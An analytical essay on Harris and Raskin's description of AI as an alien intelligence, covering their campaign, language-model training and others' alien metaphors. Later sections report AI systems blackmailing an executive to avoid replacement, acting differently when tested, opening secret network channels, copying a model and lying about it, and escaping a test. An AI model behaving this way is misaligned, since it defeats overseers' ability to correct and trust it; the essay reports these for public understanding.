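# Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin on AI as an alien intelligence, and their case for speeding up regulation through social pressure

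## Who are Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, and why did they turn to AI?

Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin are American technology critics who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit in San Francisco. They became known for criticising social media, above all through the 2020 Netflix film *The Social Dilemma*. Since early 2023 they have campaigned mostly on artificial intelligence. They argue that advanced AI is an alien intelligence, meaning that it is powerful, not human, and not understood by its own builders. They also argue that public and private pressure can bring rules before society depends on AI. In March 2023 they gave a talk called *The AI Dilemma* and, as Fortune (2023) reported, published an essay in the New York Times with the historian Yuval Noah Harari. They are among the best-known figures in a technology-ethics movement of advocacy groups, former technology workers,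 parents and lawyers who campaign against harmful design in social media and AI.

### Two designers and a nonprofit

Harris studied computer science at Stanford University, where he took a class from the head of the Persuasive Technology Lab. In 2007 he started a web company, Apture, which Google bought in 2011. In February 2013 he shared a 141-slide presentation at Google, asking the company to stop distracting its users. In an interview with the podcaster Chris Williamson, transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), he said he sent it to 50 colleagues and the next day saw 150 people reading it at once, then 500. Google made him a "design ethicist". His job was to work out how to persuade people ethically, since whatever designers decide about notifications or autoplay will influence users. He left at the end of 2015 to campaign, at first under the name Time Well Spent.

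Aza Raskin designs interfaces, as did his father, Jef Raskin, who started the Macintosh project at Apple. Aza was head of user experience at Mozilla Labs and creative lead for the Firefox browser. The notes to *Can We Still Make Humane Technology?*, an episode of *Utopias with Dr. Ramesh Srinivasan*, credit him with inventing infinite scroll, the feature that loads more material as a reader nears the bottom of a page. He has since watched companies with bad incentives use it.

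Raskin does not oppose AI as such. In 2017 he co-founded the Earth Species Project, which uses AI to study and decode animal communication. According to The Singju Post's transcript of the March 2023 talk, he told the audience that he loved a great deal about the technology and had used ChatGPT to make himself a Spanish tutor in about 15 minutes.

The two men set up the Center for Humane Technology with Randima Fernando, a former product manager at the chip company Nvidia. How I Built This' *The peril (and promise) of AI with Tristan Harris* (2024) gives the usual founding date of 2018, though the Center's tax return gives 2017 as the year of formation. Its staff make a podcast, *Your Undivided Attention*, brief legislators and advise on product design, and Harris testified to Congress in 2019, 2020 and 2021. Its newsletter has more than 180,000 subscribers. The Center now focuses on AI,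 judging by the menu on its *Youth Toolkit* page, which lists AI first among the issues and puts the toolkit, a guide to social media for young people, under "Legacy Resources".

American charities must file a public return, Form 990, with the tax authorities each year. Siviq, a site that republishes data from these returns, has the Center's return for the year to June 2025, and ProPublica's *Center For Humane Technology* page has the earlier ones.

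| Year to June | Revenue ($ million) | Spending ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| 2019 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| 2020 | 5.25 | 3.40 |
| 2021 | 3.50 | 3.03 |
| 2022 | 2.33 | 3.36 |
| 2023 | 9.46 | 3.32 |
| 2024 | 3.58 | 6.33 |
| 2025 | 5.79 | 5.81 |

In the latest year, the Center had 22 employees and received 93% of its revenue from contributions and grants. It paid Harris, its president, and Raskin, a program advisor, about $260,000 each, including benefits. It also paid a total of about $793,000 to four of its five largest contractors for communications work. The Center reported that it had increased its work on AI education and policy. Julie Guirado has since become executive director, according to the Center for Humane Technology's *Julie Guirado* profile.

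The organisation is small and spends heavily on reaching the public. Its revenue fell in the year Netflix released *The Social Dilemma* and quadrupled in the year of the AI talk. The returns do not show whether AI brought in the money, because they do not identify the donors or the months in which they gave, and the gifts may have come before the talk. Spending nearly doubled the year after the talk.

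### The race for attention

Harris and Raskin begin their account of social media with how the companies make money. A platform sells advertising, so it earns more the longer people stay. Its engineers build an algorithm that predicts which post or video will keep each user looking, and shows that one next. If extreme material holds attention better than dull material, the algorithm will select it even if nobody at the company wants outrage or envy, because the engineers designed it only to maximise engagement.

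A company that switches off autoplay out of decency loses users to competitors that leave it on. Harris calls the result a "race to the bottom of the brainstem", and he likes to quote the investor Charlie Munger: "If you show me the incentives, I'll show you the outcome." Raskin told the 2023 audience that treating addiction, disinformation and poor mental health as separate problems is playing whack-a-mole, because the same competition keeps producing all of them.

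This seems right to me as a description of incentives, and it doesn't require anyone to have intended harm. But Harris moves quickly from incentives to damage, which needs much more evidence. In the 2023 talk he blamed the pursuit of engagement for shortened attention spans, polarisation and the "breakdown of democracy". Someone who knows what an algorithm maximises knows where to look for harm, but needs separate evidence to establish how much harm there was and how much of it would have happened anyway.

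*The Social Dilemma* took the argument to a mass audience. Its director, Jeff Orlowski, interviewed Harris, Raskin and people who had worked at Google, Facebook and Twitter. They argued that the platforms track people to predict and influence what they do. Harris said the companies aimed to keep people on the service, get them to invite their friends, and earn as much advertising money as possible. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt linked social media to a rise in self-harm and suicide among American girls.

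Orlowski intercut the interviews with a drama about a fictional family. The teenage son promises to give up his phone for a week, but the algorithms lure him back with the news that his former girlfriend is seeing someone else. An actor plays the algorithms as men at a console plotting against the boy. This makes good television but muddles Harris's main point, that nobody needs to plot against users. Critics mostly praised the message and complained about the drama and the lack of nuance.

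Some 38 million households watched the film in its first four weeks on Netflix, and it won two Emmy awards. When Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak introduced Harris and Raskin in March 2023, he said it had reached 100 million people in 190 countries. He gave no source, but the number is plausible, since it would require between two and three viewers in each of those households, or many later viewers.

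### The calls of January 2023

Tristan Harris once thought that worrying about AI was a distraction. Around 2015 he went to a conference of effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, and came away frustrated. In a conversation that The Singju Post (2026) transcribed, he told the podcaster Sam Harris that they were obsessed with a future AI running out of control, while he thought social media was already a runaway AI. He now says that the progress of AI proved him wrong.

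By his account, the change came in January 2023, about six weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Friends from the technology industry who had moved to AI labs called him. They said that a large jump in capability was coming, that governments were not ready, and that the race between the companies was out of control. The jump they meant was GPT-4, OpenAI's successor to the model behind ChatGPT. They wanted him to use his connections to alert Washington and the public.

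Harris says he asked whether there weren't already a thousand people who had worked on AI safety and governance for a decade. There were, but their papers were not turning into policy. By his account, the callers already had plenty of analysis but lacked someone with an audience and contacts.

Harris and Raskin then interviewed about a hundred people in the field and turned what they heard into a slide presentation, which they gave in New York, Washington and San Francisco. Harris told The Great Simplification, a podcast, in March 2026 that the audiences included national security officials, people from the White House and the media, and contacts who had seen *The Social Dilemma*. The aim was to "wake up the institutions". The notes to the Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Dilemma* (2023), the podcast version of the talk, describe the same tour and purpose. According to the notes, the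 public was hearing about AI from chief executives' presentations, and the Center wanted it to hear what worried people inside the laboratories.

This account rests on Harris and Raskin's word. Harris names no caller and lists no interviewees in these accounts, and the details vary. In some versions he received the calls, while in others he and Raskin both did, or the Center's team did. He describes the hundred interviewees as "a hundred people across what was happening in AI" in one 2026 interview and the "top 100 people in AI" in another. If all the interviews took place between the first call and the talk of 9 March, the pair held at least ten a week, so many of them were probably short. In the best-known detail, Harris told the 2023 audience that he felt as if Robert Oppenheimer had called him in 1944 from inside the Manhattan Project, but he immediately explained that "Oppenheimer" was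 "more of a metaphor" for a large number of worried people.

I would still accept the core of the story. Harris was telling audiences about worried insiders and a coming jump in capability before OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, so he did not invent it years later for a film tour. But the story is weak evidence about AI, because an outsider cannot tell how senior the callers were or whether most of their colleagues agreed with them.

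The campaign moved easily from social media to AI because Harris applied almost the same diagnosis to both. He calls social media algorithms a "baby AI". He replaced the contest for attention with a race to develop AI, in which each company speeds up for fear of losing to a faster competitor. In March 2023, he told NBC that the launch of ChatGPT was "like firing the starting gun", according to a transcript titled *Video Link* on an online forum.

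### What a large language model is

GPT-4 is a large language model, an AI system that engineers train to predict text. Companies use these models to build chatbots, as well as AI agents that carry out tasks on a computer. How training works matters for everything Harris and Raskin claim.

The engineers start with a mathematical function that contains billions of adjustable numbers, or parameters, with random values. They run text through it and have the model assign a probability to every word that might come next. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The training program compares this guess with the word that really came next and works out a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right word:

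penalty = −ln(probability of the correct word)

A model that gave the right word a 10% chance gets a penalty of about 2.3. The penalty is about 0.7 at 50% and zero at 100%. The program uses calculus to find which way to move each parameter to make the penalty a little smaller, moves them all slightly in that direction, and repeats the process over an enormous body of text. Raskin pointed out in the 2023 talk that engineers can also use this method on images and sounds, by cutting them into pieces, lining the pieces up, and training a model to predict the missing ones.

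No one writes a rule for adding two numbers during this process. But a model that can add will predict the end of a written sum better than one that can't, so training favours parameter settings that produce correct addition. The same goes for grammar, translation and computer code. In ordinary software, a programmer writes the instructions, and another programmer can read them and find the line that produces a given behaviour. A language model has little handwritten code (Raskin put the basic design at around 200 lines), and its abilities are stored in the parameters, which programmers can't read the way they read code.

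Harris describes this as growing a "digital brain", which is roughly right but imprecise. For instance, he equates parameters with neurons, when they are closer to the strengths of the connections between neurons. "Growing" also understates how much the engineers decide. They choose the training text, then train the model further on examples of good answers, people's ratings and problems with checkable solutions, to encourage some behaviours and suppress others. Because they shape the model's behaviour through training rather than writing it out, they have to test a finished model to learn what it can do.

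Deployment is the release of a model for people to use, as a chatbot or inside another company's product. It is a separate decision from training, since a laboratory can train a model and study it for months without releasing it. Harris and Raskin's first complaint was about deployment. In March 2023 they objected that companies were putting models into wide use before anyone had tested them properly, and gave the example of the chatbot that Snapchat had added to its app, which many children used.

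## What do they mean when they call AI an alien intelligence?

Harris and Raskin objected to companies' careless deployment of AI partly because they saw it as an alien intelligence. They gave *The AI Dilemma* on 9 March 2023 at a private gathering of technologists and decision-makers in San Francisco, according to the video description on Lifeboat Foundation's *The A.I. Dilemma* page. Two weeks later, Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) wrote in a New York Times guest essay, *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, that "we have summoned an alien intelligence". They added that they knew little about it except that it was extremely powerful, offered "bedazzling gifts" and could "hack the foundations of our civilization".

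Harris and Raskin do not define the phrase in their talk or their essay. They use the word "alien" three times in the talk, which lasts about an hour, and once in the essay, where they otherwise write "nonhuman intelligence". In the surrounding passages they make four independent claims: that AI models acquire abilities nobody designed, that nobody can list what a model can do, that models do not think as people do, and that their command of language lets them influence law, politics, religion and intimate life.

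### First and second contact

They built the talk on three "rules of technology". The first is that a new technology creates a new class of responsibility. They said Americans did not need a legal right to privacy until mass-produced cameras came on the market and the lawyer Louis Brandeis had to work one out. The second rule is that a technology that confers power starts a race, and the third is that the race ends in tragedy if the racers do not coordinate.

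Harris and Raskin then described society's recent encounters with AI in terms of "first contact", the science fiction term for humanity's first meeting with a species from another planet. In their account, first contact was with social media algorithms, which choose what people see ("curation AI"). Second contact was with generative AI, which makes new text, images and sound ("creation AI").

In Harris and Raskin's account, humanity lost its first encounter with AI, which came through social media. People focused on the real benefits, such as giving everyone a voice, and overlooked the race for attention behind them. By the time they saw the harm, society depended on the platforms so much that they were hard to regulate, a condition the two call entanglement. Teenagers without a Snapchat or Instagram account had no social life, and politicians and journalists could not work outside the platforms.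 Harris and Raskin wanted governments and companies to act before the same thing happened with language models.

The comparison with social media works well as a warning about timing, but it does little to support the idea that AI is alien. The engineers behind social media failed to foresee its effects, but they knew exactly what goal they had given the algorithm, and Harris and Raskin themselves blame that goal for the damage. They said almost the opposite about the new models, which in their view were not optimising for anything in particular and were dangerous because people could use their abilities for hacking, scams, blackmail and tailored propaganda. Social media is therefore some evidence that competition can push a product into every part of life before anyone has dealt with the consequences, but because its algorithms were simple, it is no evidence that incomprehensible machines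 are dangerous.

### Gollems and the abilities nobody designed

The talk's own coinage was "Gollem-class AIs". The name came from an acronym, GLLMMs, for Generative Large Language Multimodal Models, as YU Global's *Generative Multimodal Models*, a post from Yeshiva University, explains. ("Multimodal" means that a model handles images and sound as well as text.)

*How to Create a Golem* describes the golem of Jewish tradition as a figure of clay or mud that a righteous person brings to life, perhaps by reciting divine names or by placing the word *emet*, "truth", on its forehead. Harris and Raskin took from the legend only the idea that inanimate matter suddenly gains capacities its maker did not put there. They told the audience they were not saying the models had minds or goals of their own.

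The golem legend is an awkward fit for AI. A golem's maker sets out to bring it to life and knows the words that will do it. Beyond Berlin's *When AI builds itself, Prague's Golem awakens* retells a version of the Prague story in which the rabbi tells the golem that it will not be able to talk, because speech is God's gift alone, which makes the golem an odd comparison for a language model. But a golem, unlike a visitor from space, has a maker, and Harris and Raskin mostly wanted AI's makers to take responsibility.

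Harris and Raskin used the golem to introduce the idea of an emergent ability, a skill that appears in a larger AI model although nobody designed it in or predicted it from smaller models. They said people who compare AI to electricity miss this, because pumping more current through a wire doesn't produce a new kind of intelligence. They showed models that kept failing at arithmetic as they grew, until at some size they could do it. Other models that had learned to answer questions only in English began answering them in Persian once they reached a certain size.

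Their most striking example was theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else is thinking. They said that OpenAI's GPT models had reached the level of a four-year-old in 2020, a seven-year-old in January 2022 and almost a nine-year-old that November, but that researchers had not noticed until February 2023.

The engineers had not designed the skill in this example, and nobody had listed it because nobody had tested for it. By the speakers' reckoning, the model had been available for about two years before researchers gave it the right test. Harris and Raskin then made a much stronger claim, that there is "no way to know" what else is in the models because the technology for finding out does not exist. The difference matters for policy because companies can test for overlooked skills before they release a model, but a demand for testing will not achieve much if nobody is able to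 find those skills.

In 2023, Harris and Raskin gave the least support to the idea that AI does not think as people do. They measured a model's ability in children's ages, which makes it sound like a child, and they compared training models on people's ratings to clicker-training a dog.

Harris came closer to the idea in a later podcast, Center for Humane Technology's *Have we trained AI to lie to itself*, with David Dalrymple, a researcher who questions models about themselves. Harris said there that AI has "really different ways of seeing the world" from people. (When Stephen Cave told Radiolab (2025) that AI was "profoundly alien", he meant this sort of difference, and compared AI to an octopus.)

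In the same episode, though, Harris gave an ordinary explanation for some of the strangeness. When users asked OpenAI's GPT-4o what it would like to be called, it often answered "Nova". Harris pointed out that such models learn from nearly the whole internet, including novels and film scripts about AI, so it is unsurprising that they give names from science fiction. This explanation makes the models seem less alien, because it traces their odd behaviour to human stories about robots.

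### Where the aliens appear

Harris and Raskin first mentioned an alien in the talk after their theory-of-mind example. They asked the audience to imagine a "little alien" talking to people such as Kevin Roose, the New York Times reporter whom Microsoft's Bing chatbot had recently urged to end his marriage. They immediately added that the model was not doing this "agentically", meaning as an agent with purposes of its own. The Singju Post's transcript has "agentically", but Touch the Future's separate transcript has "genetically", which loses the disclaimer.

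The second is on the Windows desktop. Microsoft had just put its chatbot in the Windows 11 taskbar, so every computer running Windows 11 had a way "to start talking to this alien intelligence". Here they were worried about how fast AI was spreading. They said Facebook took four and a half years to reach 100 million users and ChatGPT took two months.

The third comes with a suggestion about who should pay for damage. Facebook had released a model to researchers 13 days earlier, and within days somebody leaked it to the message board 4chan. Harris and Raskin passed on other people's proposal that if you release an alien and, "just like a child", it breaks something in the supermarket, you have to pay for it.

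However, the parent pays because they brought the child into the shop and the shopkeeper had no say in it, not because children are incomprehensible. The same would be true if they had brought a dog.

Comparing AI to an alien makes liability harder to establish. In ordinary negligence law, a defendant is usually liable only for harm that a reasonable person could have foreseen, so a company might argue that nobody could have predicted what its model did. The supermarket rule removes that defence, since the parent pays whether or not anyone saw the accident coming. It is a good rule for things that behave unpredictably, and the example of the child is enough to illustrate it without the alien.

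### Language as an operating system

The claim about language draws most on Harari, who had told Harris and Raskin that AI is to the "virtual and symbolic world" what nuclear weapons are to the physical one. Laws, nations, religions and friendships all depend on language. Harris and Raskin argued that if something nonhuman learns to tell persuasive stories, it is like a zero-day vulnerability (a software flaw that attackers can exploit before anyone has fixed it) in the "operating system of humanity".

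Harari and colleagues developed this idea in the Times. No human can beat a computer at chess any more, and they asked what would happen when the same became true in art, politics or religion. They thought AI could make people pull the trigger "just by telling us the right story", without having to shoot people like the robots in the *Terminator* films or plug into their brains like the machines in *The Matrix*. They also wrote that democracy is a conversation, so it becomes untenable once somebody hacks the language.

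In the talk they applied the same idea to private life. They predicted a "race to intimacy" between companies selling companion chatbots, which are designed to act as a friend, partner or confidant. They also imagined a training method called "AlphaPersuade", after AlphaGo, a program that surpassed every human at the board game Go by playing against itself millions of times. Two players would each receive a secret topic and try to make the other say positive things about it, and whoever succeeded most often would win. They said this was possible with existing technology and would produce something "better than any known human at persuasion".

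Training a model to persuade people by having it practise on itself would take more than Harris and Raskin described. A program can learn Go by playing itself because the rules determine who wins. A model that practises persuasion on a copy of itself learns what persuades the copy, but people may react differently. The developer would have to test the results on real people, although a chatbot company with millions of users is well placed to do that.

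The argument also relies on two meanings of "language". In the technical part of the talk, language is anything a model can learn to predict, even DNA, while in the cultural part it is what people use to make laws, promises and prayers. Being good at language in the first sense does not make a model good at it in the second, even if chatbots are good at both.

The "operating system" metaphor is misleading too. A computer carries out any valid instruction, whereas people ignore, dispute and misread what they hear, and somebody still has to vote for a bill that a chatbot drafts. A more modest version of the claim seems right, that a system that writes fluently can take part in every institution that relies on text, which electricity and the tractor could not. But that is a reason to worry about how *familiar* AI is. A model can move people because it learned from human writing, and a real alien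 would probably be much worse at it.

### What they ruled out in 2023

Harris and Raskin told the 2023 audience that they were not claiming AI has a mind or goals, and that they had not come to discuss the "AGI apocalypse". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.) In the standard version of that worry, as they described it, an AI becomes smarter than people, begins to improve itself, and then grants someone's wish in a disastrous way. For example, it might make its owner the richest person alive by killing everyone else. They called this concern significant and real.

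Harris and Raskin did not entirely leave out the risk of losing control of AI. They quoted a survey figure about human extinction from such a loss of control early in the talk and again near the end, and they spent some time on models that help make stronger models.

Harris and Raskin were less careful about agency in their slides than in their speech. A critical essay on the personal site jd2504 notes that one slide gave the monster representing AI the goal "INCREASE MY CAPABILITIES AND ENTANGLE MYSELF WITH SOCIETY!" An audience that sees this will probably conclude that AI has goals of its own, whatever the speakers say.

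The essay has no such disclaimers. In it, AI "knows how to exploit" human weaknesses and "is seizing the master key to civilization". The Times headlined the print version "If We Don't Master A.I., It Will Master Us".

### From little alien to invasive species

By 2025 both men were openly saying much of what they had earlier disclaimed. In November that year Harris told the podcaster Steven Bartlett that AI was uncontrollable and inscrutable. He said the companies were building "a new intelligent entity that has never before existed on planet Earth", and that it was "like building a God", according to The Singju Post (2025). Bartlett, not Harris, said that "a new alien" had entered the picture. The Center for Humane Technology used the God image again the following February in the title of a podcast episode, *The Race to Build God* (2026). Discussing jobs, Harris compared AI to "millions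 of new digital immigrants" with Nobel Prize-level ability, Fortune (2026) reported.

In April 2026 Tristan Harris told Sam Harris that people should see AI as "the first technology that thinks and makes its own decisions". He also borrowed Harari's story about the Britons, who hired Saxon mercenaries to fight off the Scots and Picts after the Romans left and ended up under Saxon rule. Raskin went furthest in mid-2026, when he said in Masters of Scale's *The race no one can win* that the companies were not making a weapon they could control: "We're unleashing an invasive species of sociopathic geniuses."

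The word "alien" in that phrase is apt. Ecologists use it for plants and animals that people have carried outside their natural range. These species spread without any intent, and they are much easier to keep out than to remove, which is very like what Harris and Raskin say about entanglement. "Sociopathic" is not apt, because it describes a character, and they had said in 2023 that there was nobody there who could have one.

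They had reasons for changing their minds. In early 2023 models mostly answered questions, but by 2026 companies were running them as agents with access to files, email and the internet, and researchers had seen some of these agents misbehave.

Harris often cites an experiment by the AI company Anthropic, which let a model read the emails of a fictional company. The model found that the company was about to replace it and that an executive was having an affair, and it blackmailed the executive to avoid being replaced. Harris says that the leading models from other companies did the same between 79% and 96% of the time.

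He says people at the White House tend to dismiss this test because, in their view, the researchers kept adjusting the situation until the model misbehaved. He told Sam Harris that Anthropic had since greatly reduced the behaviour through training, but that models now detect tests much more often and act differently when they do.

He then described a case that nobody had staged. Security staff at the Chinese company Alibaba, he said, noticed strange network activity and traced it to a model still in training, which had opened a secret channel to the outside world and started mining cryptocurrency. Raskin tells the same story, along with one about Google's Gemini. In that story, researchers placed a smaller AI model among some files and asked Gemini to clean them up. Gemini copied the smaller model to another server and lied about it.

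Cases like these undercut the 2023 statement that models were not "doing their own things out in the world", but they are weaker evidence about motives. Raskin says that the Alibaba model mined cryptocurrency so that it could buy itself more chips. The security team could observe the mining, but the motive is an interpretation. Harris himself said in the conversation with Dalrymple that "emergent and unplanned is not the same thing as conscious and intentional." Raskin's talk of sociopaths blurs that distinction by treating emergent behavior as intentional.

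Raskin admits the change and says he used to roll his eyes when researchers talked about AIs colluding against humanity. Harris now lists loss of control among the main risks, along with job losses, misuse and the concentration of power, as he told The Great Simplification.

### Does the argument need an alien?

Near the end of the 2023 talk, Harris and Raskin argued that ignorance about AI is a reason for caution. They said that even the engineers do not know what their models can do. Nobody puts passengers on an untested aircraft, or sells a drug without checking for effects that its makers could not predict. So, they argued, people may presume that a model is unsafe, and its maker should have to show that it is safe. (In its notes to the podcast version, the Center for Humane Technology mistakenly asked the makers to prove that AI is dangerous.) In the Times they added that biotech laboratories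 are not allowed to release new viruses to impress their shareholders.

Comparing AI to an alien makes this presumption feel natural. People are used to software being released unfinished and improved with updates, but few would let an alien talk to their children just because nobody had yet proved it harmful.

Still, the comparison with drugs and aircraft is enough to support the argument on its own. A chemist may know the position of every atom in a new drug and have no idea what it will do to a million patients, which is why regulators insist on trials. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s without fully understanding how they work, because experience showed that they did. Strict testing can therefore make sense even when a product's mechanism is understood, and a poorly understood mechanism is not enough to keep a product off the market. Testing is justified when a product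 could seriously harm many people and its maker cannot rule that out in advance.

Their best example fits this. One of them showed in a few minutes of testing that Snapchat's chatbot was dangerous. He posed as a 13-year-old and told it about a trip with a man 18 years older, and it responded with encouragement and advice about candles.

Raskin does not seem alarmed by non-human minds in themselves, though animal minds, unlike AI, are not the product of a race between companies. He and his colleagues at the Earth Species Project envision birds that vote and dolphins that represent themselves in court, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Animals are Talking to Each Other. Can AI Help Us Understand Them?* (2026).

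Taken literally, the alien comparison would defeat Harris and Raskin's argument. If the technology to find out what is in a model does not exist, no company can prove that its model is safe, and demanding proof amounts to a ban. In 2023 they asked for slower public deployment, not a ban, and said that research should continue. That position makes sense only if testers can learn enough about a model to decide whether to release it.

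Caution also means that people go without a useful product while its maker gathers proof. Harris answers that the benefits and dangers are not symmetrical, because an engineered pathogen could kill everyone who might have taken a new cancer drug, and the drug could not stop it. This argument is persuasive for harms on that scale, but it does not apply to bad homework help or a clumsy scam, which people can weigh against the benefits in the usual way. It therefore supports requiring strict proof for the most dangerous abilities, but not for every chatbot.

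The later claims about behaviour raise a problem that does not arise in testing drugs or aircraft. If a model can detect a test and behave better during it, a good result is weaker evidence of safety, and the developer needs other evidence, such as records of what the model does in ordinary use. This is a problem even if the model is neither conscious nor malicious, and researchers can measure whether its behaviour changes when it detects a test.

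## Who else calls AI alien, and do they mean the same thing?

Other writers called AI alien years before Harris and Raskin did, and some meant it as praise. In 2015 the website Edge asked scientists and artists what they thought about machines that think. Kevin Kelly, who writes for the technology magazine Wired, answered in *Call Them Artificial Aliens* that AI "could just as well stand for Alien Intelligence" (Kelly, 2015). He regarded human thinking as one kind of thinking among many. The AI of 2014 could already play chess and describe photographs, but it did so differently from people.

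Kelly saw this alienness as the reason to build AI. People are bad at statistics and get distracted at the wheel, so a machine that shared their habits would be little help. He thought problems such as dark matter and quantum gravity might need several kinds of mind working together. He expected people to struggle to accept answers from a mind they could not follow, as some already did with computer proofs in mathematics. He did not discuss what goals such minds might have.

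Others who answered the question disagreed about whether the same machines were alien. In one of the replies collected in *What to Think About Machines That Think* (Brockman, 2015), the writer Rolf Dobelli divided AI into "humanoid" and "alien" kinds and put almost everything then in existence in the humanoid group. Dobelli was asking whether a machine extends human thinking, while Kelly was asking how it gets its results. In another reply, the novelist Douglas Coupland rejected the comparison altogether: "UFOs didn't land and hand us new technologies". People made these technologies, so Coupland thought they could only be humanising.

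### A dot on the map of minds

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, had offered a more abstract picture in *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* (2008), which asks readers to imagine a map of every possible mind. All humans fit into a tiny dot on it because they share a brain architecture. Artificial minds could lie almost anywhere else, so one AI might differ from another more than a person differs from a petunia. The idea of this map goes back at least to a 1984 paper by Aaron Sloman, which Yampolskiy's *The Universe of Minds* (2014) takes as a starting point.

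Yudkowsky supported the warning with arithmetic. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible descriptions, so there are roughly 2^1,000,000,000,000 minds to consider, even counting only those that a trillion bits can describe. A claim that *all* of them do something has that many chances to be false, and a claim that *at least one* does it has that many chances to be true. He concluded that nobody should generalise about what "AIs" will do, least of all by imagining what a person would do in their place.

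This undermines confident pessimism as much as confident optimism, because a wide range of possible minds does not make hostile ones likely. Engineers also don't pick minds from that range at random. They train language models on human writing, which may make the models much more like human minds than most possible minds are. How much more is hard to say, since a system could learn to predict what people write without working the way human minds do.

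### The shoggoth

AI researchers had a joke about that possibility. On 30 December 2022, a Twitter user called Tetraspace posted two drawings of a shoggoth, a monster covered in eyes and tentacles from the horror fiction of H. P. Lovecraft. Tetraspace labelled one "GPT-3", after OpenAI's earlier language model, and the other, which had a small smiley-face mask on one tentacle, "GPT-3 + RLHF". RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the training on people's ratings that makes a chatbot helpful and polite. According to Know Your Meme's *Shoggoth with Smiley Face*, Tetraspace was replying to a user who had written that humans couldn't accept the truth about GPT-3 and so had made it understandable.

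Tetraspace later told the New York Times that the monster stood for "something that thinks in a way that humans don't understand", and did not have to be evil or sentient. In *Meme in AI*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, O'Toole (2024) quotes this explanation but interprets the picture more darkly, as a creature that pretends to care about human needs but is indifferent to them. The drawing fits both Tetraspace's point about how the creature thinks and O'Toole's about its motives.

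The image spread quickly. Genetic Literacy Project's *What is the Shoggoth?* (2023) reprints the opening of the Times article, in which an AI executive with a shoggoth sticker on a laptop calls it "the most important meme in A.I." Elon Musk posted a version on 22 February 2023, about two weeks before Harris and Raskin's talk. The team at Lightcone, which runs the forum LessWrong, uses "shoggoth" as its everyday word for a language model. A team member explained in a comment on *The LLM shoggoth meme is weirder than you think* that the word reminds them they are working with "alien entities" they don't fundamentally understand or trust.

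Lovecraft's shoggoths, though, were manufactured servants rather than visitors from space. The essay *The LLM shoggoth meme is weirder than you think* explains that an alien race made them, gave them orders in language, and lost its civilisation when they revolted. They can speak only by imitating their makers' voices. The comparison suits a language model rather well, and it draws attention back to the people who make the model.

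Researchers also argued about whether there was a monster behind the mask. Lambert recounts a LessWrong discussion from March 2023 in *What's With the Shoggoths?*, a history of the image for a course on training models. One writer asked whether a model has any real identity or is "just a pile of masks". Gwern replied that masks don't compute, so something underneath must be doing the acting. The answer matters for safety. If training hides a stable agent, polite behaviour is little evidence of what the agent would do when free to act. If training instead selects one character from the many a model can play, developers need to know what could make the model switch to another.

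Farrell and Shalizi (2023) made the monster seem less threatening in a different way. In *Behold the AI shoggoth*, published in The Economist, they argued that language models resemble markets and bureaucracies, which are much older. Governments regulate national economies even though nobody fully understands those either.

### Harari's agent and Clark's crowd

Harari, who wrote the Times essay with Harris and Raskin, has his own version of the metaphor. In his April 2023 talk *AI And The Future Of Humanity*, Harari (2023) said there was no evidence that AI had consciousness or feelings, and that it could threaten civilisation without either. AI can write a new book, whereas a printing press can only copy one that somebody has written. Harari expected AI to imitate human culture for its first few years and then leave it behind, until people were living "inside the dreams and fantasies of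 an alien intelligence". Because he expects AI to become alien gradually, its present resemblance to people does not refute him, but this also makes his claim difficult to test.

Harari wanted governments to ban the release of more powerful tools until developers had made them safe, but to let research continue. The first regulation he proposed would require an AI to disclose that it is an AI. This rule would work however the machine thinks, because it protects people from mistaking a program for a person.

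By 2024, when discussing his book *Nexus*, Harari put more weight on AI's ability to make decisions. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview with Noema magazine, he called AI alien because it "thinks, makes decisions and processes information in a fundamentally different way than humans". He said AI was an agent and not a tool, because people had to decide which city to bomb with the atom bomb, but an AI can make that decision itself. He pointed to banks that let AI decide on loans, and warned dictators that they were bringing in a subordinate they could not control.

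Whether an intelligence is an agent is a separate question from whether it is alien. A loan officer makes decisions but is human, while a chess program chooses its moves in an inhuman way but decides nothing outside the game. In Harari's example, the bank gave the machine its authority and can withdraw it. A law could require the bank to withdraw that authority, or give customers a right of appeal, without settling how the machine thinks.

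In February 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, used the alien comparison for AI agents interacting with one another. In *Import AI 443*, he described Moltbook, a social network where tens of thousands of AI agents posted and replied, and compared it to reading Reddit "if 90% of the posters were aliens pretending to be humans". Many of the posts were ordinary, including cryptocurrency scams and an analysis of what the ten most popular posts had in common. But Clark expected such places to fill with agents that talk in unfamiliar languages, trade in their own currencies and leave humans feeling alone. He proposed building translation agents and sending them in as "emissaries", with enough safeguards that the other agents could not win them over.

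### "An Alien Mind"

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the essay *An Alien Mind* on the company's website on 6 September 2026, days after OpenAI began to roll out its model GPT-6 Astra. Pachocki (2026) begins with a night in mid-2023. Early results had convinced him and a colleague that they could train models to reason at length, and they stayed at the office trying to absorb the idea that they would live to see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves". He now expects progress to lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI does more and more of the work of developing AI.

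Pachocki describes AI as "grown more than designed", much as Harris talks of growing a "digital brain". He considers the result too complex for anyone to describe fully, though researchers can identify small mechanisms inside it, as neuroscientists do in a brain. He writes that large training runs are experiments and that their results sometimes surprise the people who run them.

He then turns to alignment, the problem of getting an AI to try to do the right thing by human standards. Since machine intelligence comes from a different process than human intelligence, he argues, nobody can assume that it follows human principles or applies them to new situations as a person would. He sees a weakness in each of the two main methods of teaching it to do so:

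- Developers can reward a model for actions that fit a written set of principles. This works well on average but may fail in situations the training did not cover. In a recent incident, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. They refrained from manipulating people, as their training required, but took other actions that violated the spirit of what they had learned.
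- They can train it on texts that encourage good behaviour, or steer it towards the well-behaved characters it has read about. Later training on very hard tasks can then teach the model to bend its good-sounding reasoning to reach the goal.

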